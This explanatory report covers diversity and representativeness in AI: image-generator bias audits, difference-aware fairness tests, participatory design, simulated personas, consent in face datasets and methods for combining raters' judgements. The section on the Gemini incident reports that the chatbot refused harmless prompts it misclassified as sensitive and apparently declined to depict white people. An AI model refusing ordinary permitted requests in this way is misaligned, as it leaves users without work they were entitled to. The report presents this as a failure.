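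*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared images from three models with US census data on 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most and gave people lighter, less varied skin tones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced the widest range of skin tones but differed most from the census data overall.

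An image generator can show racial groups in equal numbers and still portray them unequally. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, with prompts that named a race or nationality but never mentioned looks. On both of the main automatic scores for attractiveness, every generator's images of white people scored higher than its images of Black people. Bias in the scoring software can't explain the whole gap, because on one score the gap was 0.61 standard deviations in generated faces and 0.23 in photographs of real people.

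The same audit also gives reason for caution about using automatic scores to track changes over time. The scores indicated that newer versions of OpenAI's and Midjourney's generators were moving closer to ordinary human looks, but the 550 people who rated a sample of the faces saw little change in OpenAI's and a move away from ordinary looks in Midjourney's.

### The Gemini incident

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Three weeks later, it had to stop the chatbot from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

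The feature ran on the image model Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Because Gemini had users all over the world, Google also wanted it to show a range of people. Raghavan gave the examples of requests for football players or someone walking a dog, where a user probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

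Gizmodo (2024) reported that users who asked Google's Gemini for historical scenes got Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to show white people at all. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* said the tool often downplayed or ignored white people. The July 2025 US order against "woke AI" used errors of this kind as its main example.

Raghavan said that the tuning for variety did not account for requests that clearly should not show a range of people. He said the model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it misclassified as sensitive. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any particular group.

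The immediate change was the pause, and Google promised extensive testing before ending it. In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing.

Raghavan is candid about the failure but doesn't say how the tuning worked or what mix of people Google was aiming for, so outsiders had no target to check the fix against. By January 2026, a later Google model was generating images of people again. When Balestrio used this model through Google's service for developers, it produced women 94% of the time and almost nobody whom the software classed as non-white. The Gemini app may behave differently, but these results are far from the range of people Raghavan described.

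### What diversity prompts cost in historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error systematically in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They listed 756 groups of people who took part in historical events, with the races or sexes present in each. A language model proposed the events and labelled the groups from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

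The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion for a picture of each group, with and without a phrase asking for diversity. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories. The main score is the share of categories that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it gets five of the seven categories right, or 71%, and has two too many, a surplus of 29%. The results for race with DALL-E 3 were as follows.

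| Prompt | Categories right | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Asking for people "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| The same, after a language model reasons step by step | 64.8% | 21.1% |
| The same, with facts a language model recalls | 66.1% | 22.0% |
| The same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% |

Adding the diversity phrase lowered the score by about 8 points, or a little over half a category per picture. Even with the plain prompt, about a third of the categories were wrong. Some of those errors may come from the software, since one mislabelled face in a crowd can add a category.

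Retrieved facts more than made up for the loss. Part of the advantage comes from the test's design, because the facts and the answer key came from the same kind of Wikipedia search. The result shows that DALL-E 3 can follow historical facts when it has them, but it would do less well on events that Wikipedia covers badly. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable, because a language model could work out that only men had taken part in an event and still plan to add women.

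The paper's headline figure, an 11% drop in accuracy, is less reliable than the table because it is an average that includes the gender results. One row of those results is identical for both image models, which looks like a copying error.

### When groups should be treated differently

Language models make similar mistakes in text. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report that Claude said military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They attribute these errors to treating every distinction between groups as a bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were built on the idea that a fair model ignores group differences.

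Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive fairness questions, which are about how the world is, from normative ones, which are about how it should be. Correlation questions leave open which of the two the answer should reflect. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" is a correlation question, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what the image should show.

Their own test has 16,000 descriptive and normative questions. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it doesn't. For example, a US synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, though most employers may not choose staff by religion. The test gives two scores:

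difference awareness = A ÷ all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + W)

Here A is the number of times the model correctly picks out a group, and W is the number of times it picks one out when it should treat the groups alike. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right where groups differ, and wrongly picks out a group in 200 of the other 1,000, it scores 0.60 (600/1,000) and 0.75 (600/800). A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero for difference awareness, though it would look perfectly fair on many older tests.

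GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on those older tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Adding an instruction to avoid bias nearly always reduced difference awareness. Models that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. When instructed to pay more attention to differences, models also began to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

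The models date from 2024, and multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model writes a letter or a story. Some of the normative questions also treat a contested answer as correct. One set is about whether a profession should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, and "no additional effort" can count as a wrong answer. Someone who opposes affirmative action could reasonably leave that set out, and Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the sets. Instructions to avoid bias also made performance somewhat worse on the descriptive questions, whose answers are much harder to dispute.

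Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate as an example of how to handle questions with no single answer. The same Turkish sentence can mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and the service offers both translations. An image generator could similarly offer images of several doctors or ask the user which they want.

### Names, viewpoints and sameness in text

A requirement for generated text also needs a target. Names are the easiest case, because a developer could ask a model for 1,000 detective stories and compare the detectives' surnames with census records, without needing software to classify faces. For viewpoints, which are harder, the requirement would have to specify whether each answer should cover several views or different answers should favour different ones. It would also have to define the reference population as the public, experts or the user's own community.

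*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that the value of variety depends on the task, and that most creative writing and brainstorming benefit from it. Variety is a fault in some other tasks, such as giving the safe dose of a medicine, where everyone who asks should get the same answer.

The best-known evidence that models are too uniform is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). It reports that when 25 language models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, so "two clusters" is the wrong description. But the answers were still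 concentrated, with an effective number of only 1.9 metaphors among the 617 answers that committed to one.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that answers about time were among the least varied across twelve topics. Their most serious objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't compare models with people, who might well choose rivers too if asked for a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind* concludes that developers need to change how they train models, but Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt.

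*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises findings that when writers got ideas from a language model, readers rated their individual stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike as a set. It also reports that models trained to follow human preferences show far less variety in their concepts than human populations do. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces this sameness to base models, which have not yet had that training, but also cites studies in which the training reduced variety further, so both stages may contribute.

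Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that model-assisted writing is less varied than what people write on their own, but much weaker evidence about whose names, cultures or opinions are left out. Counting river metaphors doesn't measure this, because a model could use many different metaphors and still set every story in the same country.

### Correcting a distortion or adding one

Supporters of output requirements point out that the defaults are already wrong. A model that shows women as at most 18% of scientists underrepresents them, so correcting it makes the pictures more accurate. Supporters also worry about how the pictures affect people. Mucher and colleagues imagine a pupil who asks her school's AI for a picture of a lawyer six times and gets a white man every time, and they cite research in which biased AI output increased viewers' implicit bias. In an experiment with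 570 people, Alvero and colleagues found that those who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces rated photographs of real job candidates as less hireable. That experiment concerned looks, not race, so it supports the worry only indirectly.

Critics object that a hidden instruction changes what the user asked for, and that the people who write it are deciding how society should look. The Gemini pictures were plainly false, and equal shares can also mislead. If half of all generated surgeons are women, when the real figure in the US is 22%, viewers may conclude that the profession has already closed its gender gap. On legal grounds, Mucher and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and that a government that forced AI companies to meet demographic targets might be compelling speech. They prefer audits that publish how far a model's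 output departs from census figures and leave the judgement to the buyer.

The critics are right about historical scenes and other prompts with a factual answer, but the supporters are right where a model is more skewed than the world it depicts, since using real occupational shares would improve both accuracy and representation. The two sides still disagree about whether pictures should go beyond the real shares. A children's publisher has good reason to want equal numbers of women and men in its pictures of surgeons, while a newspaper illustrating an article on inequality in medicine has good reason not to. A developer can't serve both with one secret default, but it could use real shares unless the user asks for something else, publish that rule, and show users any words it adds to their prompts.

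## Who takes part in design and data collection, and on what terms

Developers usually decide which groups to test, how many errors to accept and who should appear in generated images. The people affected could make some of these choices instead. Projects described as participatory vary greatly in how many of these choices they leave to those people.

### From consulting to owning

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four modes of participation. The table applies them to the housing office's repairs line and to real projects.

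| Mode | What participants do | On the repairs line | Real project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consult | State their preferences | Tenants answer a survey about the line | Most of the 80 projects in the review |
| Include | Discuss options that others have set | Tenants debate whether a failed call should go to staff or prompt a call back | SEEK's workshop on two recruitment features |
| Collaborate | Create designs with the developers | Tenants help write the questions the line asks | A social robot project in which participants suggested designs and checked the final ones |
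| Own | Decide what to build and how to decide it | A tenants' association decides whether to have the line at all | Collectives of African language researchers and of queer AI researchers |

The SEEK workshop came after the review. It fits the second mode because the company had already chosen the features. However, the participants were the company's own staff, not job seekers.

Delgado and colleagues read 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the people who ran them. Most of the projects only consulted participants.

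| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants had a say in the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants helped shape the system's purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
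| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The count of zero is partly a result of the reviewers' search for AI projects, which would have missed a project whose participants had turned AI down at the start. But few projects let participants influence the model itself, even though the choice of its objective or threshold often determines who bears its errors.

### Why participation may not be a fix

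Participatory design dates back to 1970s Scandinavia, where workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that AI companies could use the same language for "participation-washing", which makes an exploitative arrangement look fair. They describe three forms of participation:

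- **Work.** People label images, solve the puzzles that prove they are human, and generate traffic data by using a map. Much of this work is unpaid, and many of the people doing it never agreed to it.
- **Consultation.** Experts hold a few workshops and then leave. Where cities require workshops before they grant a building permit, the experts may go through the motions and ignore what people tell them.
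- **Justice.** Designers and communities form a long partnership from which both benefit.

*Power to the People?* (2022) defines participation more narrowly, arguing that people participate only if they know they are doing so, which would exclude most of the map users. It also recounts how large US companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The products improved, but the people who helped design them did not necessarily benefit.

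Sloane and colleagues mainly argue that participation is hard to scale. A software company profits by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, but participation depends on local knowledge, so it has to start again in each new place. If tenants in Leeds help to design a repairs line and the developer then sells it in Chennai, the developer can still advertise it as designed with tenants without having consulted any in Chennai.

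The argument is strong for products sold worldwide and much weaker for a system that one city builds for itself. Sloane and colleagues still want developers to use participation. They ask companies to budget for it in each new setting, pay people for work they now do for free, and let them opt out. They also propose a searchable database of failed participation projects so that designers can learn from them.

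People who run participatory projects say that a little participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" in practice often meant two hours, and that getting "80% closer" to a goal was a win. Another favoured lighter methods, such as follow-up surveys, for people who didn't want to attend workshops.

Delgado and colleagues answer that some participation is worse than none, because a token consultation can take the place of a real one. Both sides have a point, since the value of the two hours depends on what the developer does with them. They are useful if tenants explain that the line cuts off people who stammer and the developer fixes it. But tenants would be better off not attending if the office has already signed the contract and just wants a photograph of them at a workshop. A developer can make this less likely by publishing, before the first meeting,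 which decisions are still open and who will make them.

### What participation costs

The people Delgado and colleagues interviewed wanted to involve participants more than they managed to. University researchers had to publish quickly and often worked in semester-long projects, and one began a multi-year project hoping that funding would turn up. Company researchers had to justify the work against targets set by senior managers. Participation was also limited by time. In a project on allocating resources, volunteers had only about a minute to make each allocation, so the community could not vote on every one.

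One project asked people to choose between pairs of options and trained models on their answers to vote on their behalf. But participants changed their minds along the way. Some first wanted resources near their own homes, then began to consider poverty elsewhere. A model trained on their first answers would have kept voting according to views they no longer held.

More participants also bring more conflicts. One interviewee working on public services listed state agencies, courts, judges, lawyers and software contractors, all with a stake in the same algorithm. The children it affected had no say, because the law did not let them make such decisions. Whose demands take priority is a political choice that a workshop can inform but not settle.

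People are often invited to take part only after the decision to use AI has been made, when they can influence only how it is used. Invitations also tend to go to the people who are easiest to reach. One researcher admitted that a project had left out the people it was meant to benefit.

### Staff who speak for a group

Many teams save time by asking someone else to speak for the people affected. In projects that Delgado and colleagues describe, teachers stood in for children and actors stood in for patients. One interviewee recruited colleagues who shared a background with the intended users, but admitted that people who work at technology companies are "strange in different ways".

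Representing affected groups is one reason for wanting a diverse development team, but Zowghi and da Rimini warn that team members should not have to stand in for those groups, whose own members disagree with one another. A deaf engineer may well notice that a voice assistant has no text option, but can't report what deaf pensioners think of it without asking them.

The evidence that demographically diverse teams build fairer systems is weak. Cowgill and colleagues found that programs written by women were no less biased than those written by men. Fair access to good jobs is reason enough to hire widely, whether or not doing so makes systems fairer.

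### Interviews with simulated people

A language model can also play the missing participant. Bano, Zowghi and Gervasi (2023), in *A Vision for Operationalising Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, propose a tool for this, which would work in six steps:

1. The developers build a store of personas (fictional users) from census data, social media and suggestions from the project's sponsors, and keep it up to date.
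2. An analyst describes the planned system and the attributes that matter. The language model suggests further personas that the analyst might not have considered.
3. An image generator gives each persona a face.
4. The analyst chooses whom to interview. If the relevant groups are known, the analyst picks matching personas. If they aren't, the tool puts the same few questions to the whole store.
5. The analyst interviews the personas by chat, with the model writing their answers.
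6. The model turns the interviews into user stories.

Bano and colleagues give three reasons for the tool. It would cost less than recruiting people. It would cover combinations of attributes that are hard to find, such as a wheelchair user returning to education after a war. It would also keep a record so developers could trace each design decision to the need behind it.

Bano and colleagues' invented examples show the limits of the idea. "Amina", who wears a hijab, wants a border gate to recognise her without her taking it off. "Miguel", who has dyslexia, wants his lessons read aloud. An analyst could have guessed both needs from the descriptions. A real woman might have objected to something missing from Amina's profile, such as who sees her photograph afterwards. The record is also weak because it leads back to a sentence written by a model, not to anyone's experience. They called their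 early trials encouraging but reported no comparison with real participants.

### How well models imitate groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether language models answering as members of a group come closer to what members write or to what outsiders imagine they would write. They put nine open-ended questions to 3,200 people in the United States and to four models, which they told to answer as members of 16 groups. For some questions, they also asked people outside a group to answer as if they belonged to it.

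For several groups, the models' answers were closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members. On what life in America is like for a person with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). For non-binary people, this was true in 16 of 24. When GPT-4 gave a blind person's view of immigration, its answer focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect largely disappeared when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

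A second problem, which the researchers call flattening, is that a model's answers vary too little within a group. In 100 answers, the two GPT models usually covered only three of five possible positions, and nearly every human group was more varied. When models answered as non-binary people, the answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

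Wang and colleagues attribute both problems to training. Web text rarely identifies its author, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Training also favors the most likely answers, which makes unusual ones rarer. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black men in most cases. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, added variety, but GPT-4 started producing nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's.

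An analyst who only wants a wide range of ideas may not need demographic labels. Random personas with hobbies and pets produced at least as much variety as personas defined by race or gender, without the stereotyped "Hey girl!" that GPT-4 produced when it played a Black woman.

These models date from 2023, but newer ones have related faults. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from a US survey and a survey of 63 countries. They compared each model with a simple lookup table of the most common answers among real people with the same demographics. The models at best matched the table on the US questions and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on the international ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

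The models also exaggerated how much identity predicts opinion. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Flattening can produce part of this exaggeration by itself. For two groups of equal size whose average answers are a distance d apart, with a standard deviation of s within each group, the share of variation that group membership explains is

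share = (d/2)² / ((d/2)² + s²)

If the gap between two equal-sized groups' averages (d) is 0.25 and the standard deviation within each group (s) is 1, differences between the groups account for 1.5% of the total variance. If a model cuts s to a third and leaves the averages unchanged, that share rises to 12%. If it also triples the gap between the averages, the share reaches 56%. Chen and colleagues found that the models widened gaps between groups by two to four times. A developer who relied on them might build separate features for groups that want much the same thing.

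Giving a model more information about a person does little to help it simulate their answers accurately. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "twin" with the real person in 19 new studies. The table shows accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's real answers |
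| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. The researchers estimate that this is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten real people, a number most projects can afford to survey.

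Testing a system only with simulated users can also hide that it works less well for some groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-4o customer service agent handle shop orders for real and simulated customers. They chose the tasks so that the agent succeeded with simulated customers half the time on average. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 people.

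Simulation has had some successes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes work on 57 surveys about personal care products, in which simulated buyers' rankings matched real buyers' rankings nearly as closely as real buyers' rankings matched the ones they gave when asked again. It also cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results. These findings are compatible with the failures, because a diversity requirement depends on getting particular groups right, and a model can rank products by average appeal without doing that.

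Personas are therefore reasonable for rehearsing an interview or listing people to recruit. Wang and colleagues also accept them where questions would distress real participants or where a study would otherwise cost too much. But using personas does not show that anyone has consulted a group, so they should not count toward a requirement to consult one. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) stays within this limit. It is a design tool that simulates how neurodivergent people might use an interface, with editable assumptions, but it does not speak as a neurodivergent person. In *LLMREI* (2025), the model instead interviews real people. That could cut the cost of hearing from many of them, although its developers still want human interviewers for sensitive subjects.

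### Collecting faces: Pixel 4, Diversity in Faces and FHIBE

People also take part by supplying data, and a demand for more data from an under-represented group can lead to abuse. In 2019, Google hired contractors through the staffing firm Randstad to collect a varied sample of faces, because it wanted the face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone to work for all skin tones. Former contractors told the Daily News that they were sent to find people with darker skin. Those quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) said they offered $5 gift cards, described the scan as a "selfie game" and pressed people to sign consent forms without reading them. One said they were told to approach homeless people, who were "the least likely to say anything to the media".

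Accounts differ on who gave that order. Fortune (2019) attributed it to Google managers. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* reported that the person who described the order for Atlanta said no Google manager was present. The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019) reported that Google suspended the programme.

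IBM did not recruit participants for its Diversity in Faces dataset, also from 2019. It took about a million faces from photographs on the website Flickr, which the photographers had released under Creative Commons licences. These licences let others reuse the photographs, but they don't establish whether the people pictured want to help train face recognition, and IBM did not ask them.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is an example of more careful data collection. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Every participant signed a consent form that covered use in AI, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Of 27 other datasets that researchers had used to test fairness, only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn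 by their makers.

People whose images are in FHIBE, Sony's image benchmark, can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony aims to act on a withdrawal request within 30 days by publishing a new version without the person's images and telling users to delete the old one. Sony can't undo software or publications that others have already based on the images. Users may test systems on FHIBE but may not train them on it, except to develop ways of detecting or reducing bias.

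Collecting FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, and legal work, quality checks and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total was roughly $380 per person, excluding the time of 25 Sony staff. These costs limit how many people a developer can include. FHIBE's images cover 1,234 intersectional groups by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images per group. Testing 457 people in each of 24 groups, as in the earlier example, would cost about $1.7 million for collection alone at Sony's rate.

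Sony's safeguards also excluded some people. Participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony did not accept residents of mainland China or four US states, or adults whose disability or illness might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse. Older people are under-represented. The high pay raises a different concern, because 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income countries, where 12 times the minimum wage may be hard to refuse. But lower pay would have left participants poorer without making them freer to refuse. Sony did warn them that strangers might misuse their pictures, for instance to make deepfakes.

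The Pixel 4 collection and FHIBE would satisfy a requirement for more dark-skinned faces equally well. Such a requirement should therefore specify how the developer will recruit people, what it will pay them, what they will agree to and how they can withdraw.

### Refusing to be counted

Some people do not want to be included on any terms. One reason is surveillance. If the police already search for Black people's faces more often than white people's, a Black resident may see little benefit in helping facial recognition software to recognise them. Another reason is loss of control, because a photograph given to improve a phone can end up in a product its subject would never have agreed to.

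Refusing to take part can disadvantage a group if the system goes ahead anyway. For example, patients who keep their records out of a cancer model may get worse predictions from it. Refusal makes most sense when better accuracy would mainly encourage more use of a system that harms the group, and least when the group needs the service and has no alternative.

Individual consent can't settle every case, because one person's data can reveal things about a whole community. Indigenous peoples, whose languages, land and health outsiders have long studied without giving much back, have developed principles for this. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, ask for four things:

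- **Collective benefit:** the community gains from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control:** Indigenous peoples govern data about themselves, including who has access.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data show how this supports the community's self-determination.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including any later use.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from its community's recordings, and it controls who else may use the recordings. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, the community owns the project.

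Group authority is difficult because someone has to speak for the community, and some members may disagree. But it gives a developer a body to ask. That body can say no, and a representativeness requirement should allow for this. If a group declines, the developer should record the refusal and should not fill the gap with scraped or synthetic faces. The developer should also offer the group's members a service that does not depend on the system.

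## Whose judgements train and test a model

Chatbots learn from people's opinions as well as from data. After a language model has learned from text, developers show raters several answers to the same request and ask which is best. A second model learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Other raters judge whether the chatbot's answers are safe.

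The raters can be a very small group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes an early public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which 115 people supplied 169,352 comparisons. A representativeness requirement can therefore apply to raters as well as to data.

### A vote among 100 raters

Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority. Eighteen people in the majority (20%) and eight in the minority (80%) find it harmful. That is 26% of all raters, so a simple vote would label the answer harmless. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the figure to 50%, and the result then depends on the rule for ties.

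If a minority makes up 10% of both users and raters, the pool of raters is representative, but a simple vote still overrules the minority when most of its raters disagree with the rest. Recruiting more minority raters wouldn't change the result until they were more than half the pool. A requirement about raters therefore has to specify how to combine their judgements as well as whom to recruit.

Most projects also use far fewer than 100 raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual number at three to five per conversation. Three raters drawn at random from this pool would include nobody from the minority about 73% of the time.

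### Safety ratings by group

For the main part of DICES, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a rating counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

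Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular verdict. Most of the ethnic groups had only 21 to 25 people, so a group's verdict on any single conversation is uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way.

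The majority of raters also disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. A developer who replaced the experts with a majority vote of a diverse crowd would have passed many more conversations as safe.

Aroyo and colleagues left 19 of the 123 raters out of their results after judging them unreliable, for example because they worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This is sensible quality control, but it could also exclude someone who sincerely found every conversation unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that distinguishing sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

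### Preferences across countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied which language model answers people prefer. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, often controversial ones, and rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this may be chance, because random samples of 100 people barely distinguished the top ten models. No model suited everyone, and US participants chose even the most popular one at most 45% of the time when they compared it with three others. The sample covers many countries but includes only English speakers, and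 it leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can express only the preferences that the available answers allow. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. To see how much the choice of answers matters, they had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, each with four answers to choose from. Three of the answers varied in the values they expressed, such as religious tradition or secular reason, and personal freedom or security.

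Zhang and colleagues found that people within each country they studied differed widely in the values they preferred, but that the 21 language models they tested did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular reason and personal freedom, a combination that only 41% of people preferred. That figure may be too low, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model to the three other options.

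The similarity of a model's answers limits what a developer can learn from raters. When a model produced four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained on the more varied answers learned a chosen set of values far better. But a language model rather than people picked the preferred answers in that experiment, so it shows what training can achieve but not whether users would be happier.

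The researchers used the same technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries.

| | DICES (main part) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 104 after exclusions | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Task | Judge whether a conversation is safe | Rate answers in their own conversations | Choose the best of four answers |
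| Comparisons not in English | None | 1% | 66% |
| People judging the same item | All 104 | Usually one | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

### How much is group and how much is individual

The two groups in the voting example disagree sharply, but group membership explains only about a sixth of the variation in their ratings. The calculation divides the variance between the groups by the total variance:

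between groups = 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.26)² + 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.26)² = 0.032

total = 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192

share explained = 0.032 / 0.192 ≈ 17%

The other 83% is disagreement within the groups, mostly between the 18 members of the majority who find the answer harmful and the 72 who don't. With 50 raters from each group, the share explained would rise to 36%, even though nobody's opinion had changed. A low share can therefore simply mean that one group is small.

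The real datasets suggest that individual differences are large. In the YouGov survey, each country had many people in all four combinations of values, so nationality alone is a poor guide to what someone wants. Kirk and colleagues found several groups of participants who had asked nearly the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Even when the question was the same, individuals preferred different answers. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic traits influenced safety ratings more than others.

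It still makes sense to recruit raters by group, because otherwise the views of small groups may not appear at all. But a developer should keep each person's ratings separate. Averaging the minority's ratings in the example into a single "harmful" label would hide the views of the two members who disagree.

### Five ways to combine judgements

The table shows the result each method gives for the answer in the voting example and how many raters would agree with that result. The jury has four members from the majority and eight from the minority, so about 60% of the jury finds the answer harmful.

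| Method | Result | All raters who agree | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Pass | 74% | 80% | 20% |
| Equal group weights, with ties counted as harmful | Block | 26% | 20% | 80% |
| Chosen jury | Block | 26% | 20% | 80% |
| Match the spread of opinion | Block 26% of the time | 62% | 64% | 36% |
| Adapt to each user, with perfect predictions | Pass or block for each person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

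A developer who uses the majority vote as the correct label would give the first method a score of 100% on this answer, even though 26 of the 100 raters disagreed with it. The same happens with real data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a detector of toxic comments that scored 0.95 for area under the curve against the usual labels, but 0.73 once the labels of dissenting raters counted too.

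Equal group weights and the jury score worst when measured over all raters, because they give the minority more influence than its share of the raters would. That low score is no reason to reject them if the developer chose them for that purpose. Choosing the method first and then reporting agreement within each group would be more informative.

Gordon and colleagues built the jury method for online forums. A moderator sets the makeup of the jury, for instance six women and six men divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system has learned from past labels how each rater tends to judge comments. It fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit that makeup and predicts their votes on a new comment. It then repeats this with other raters and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

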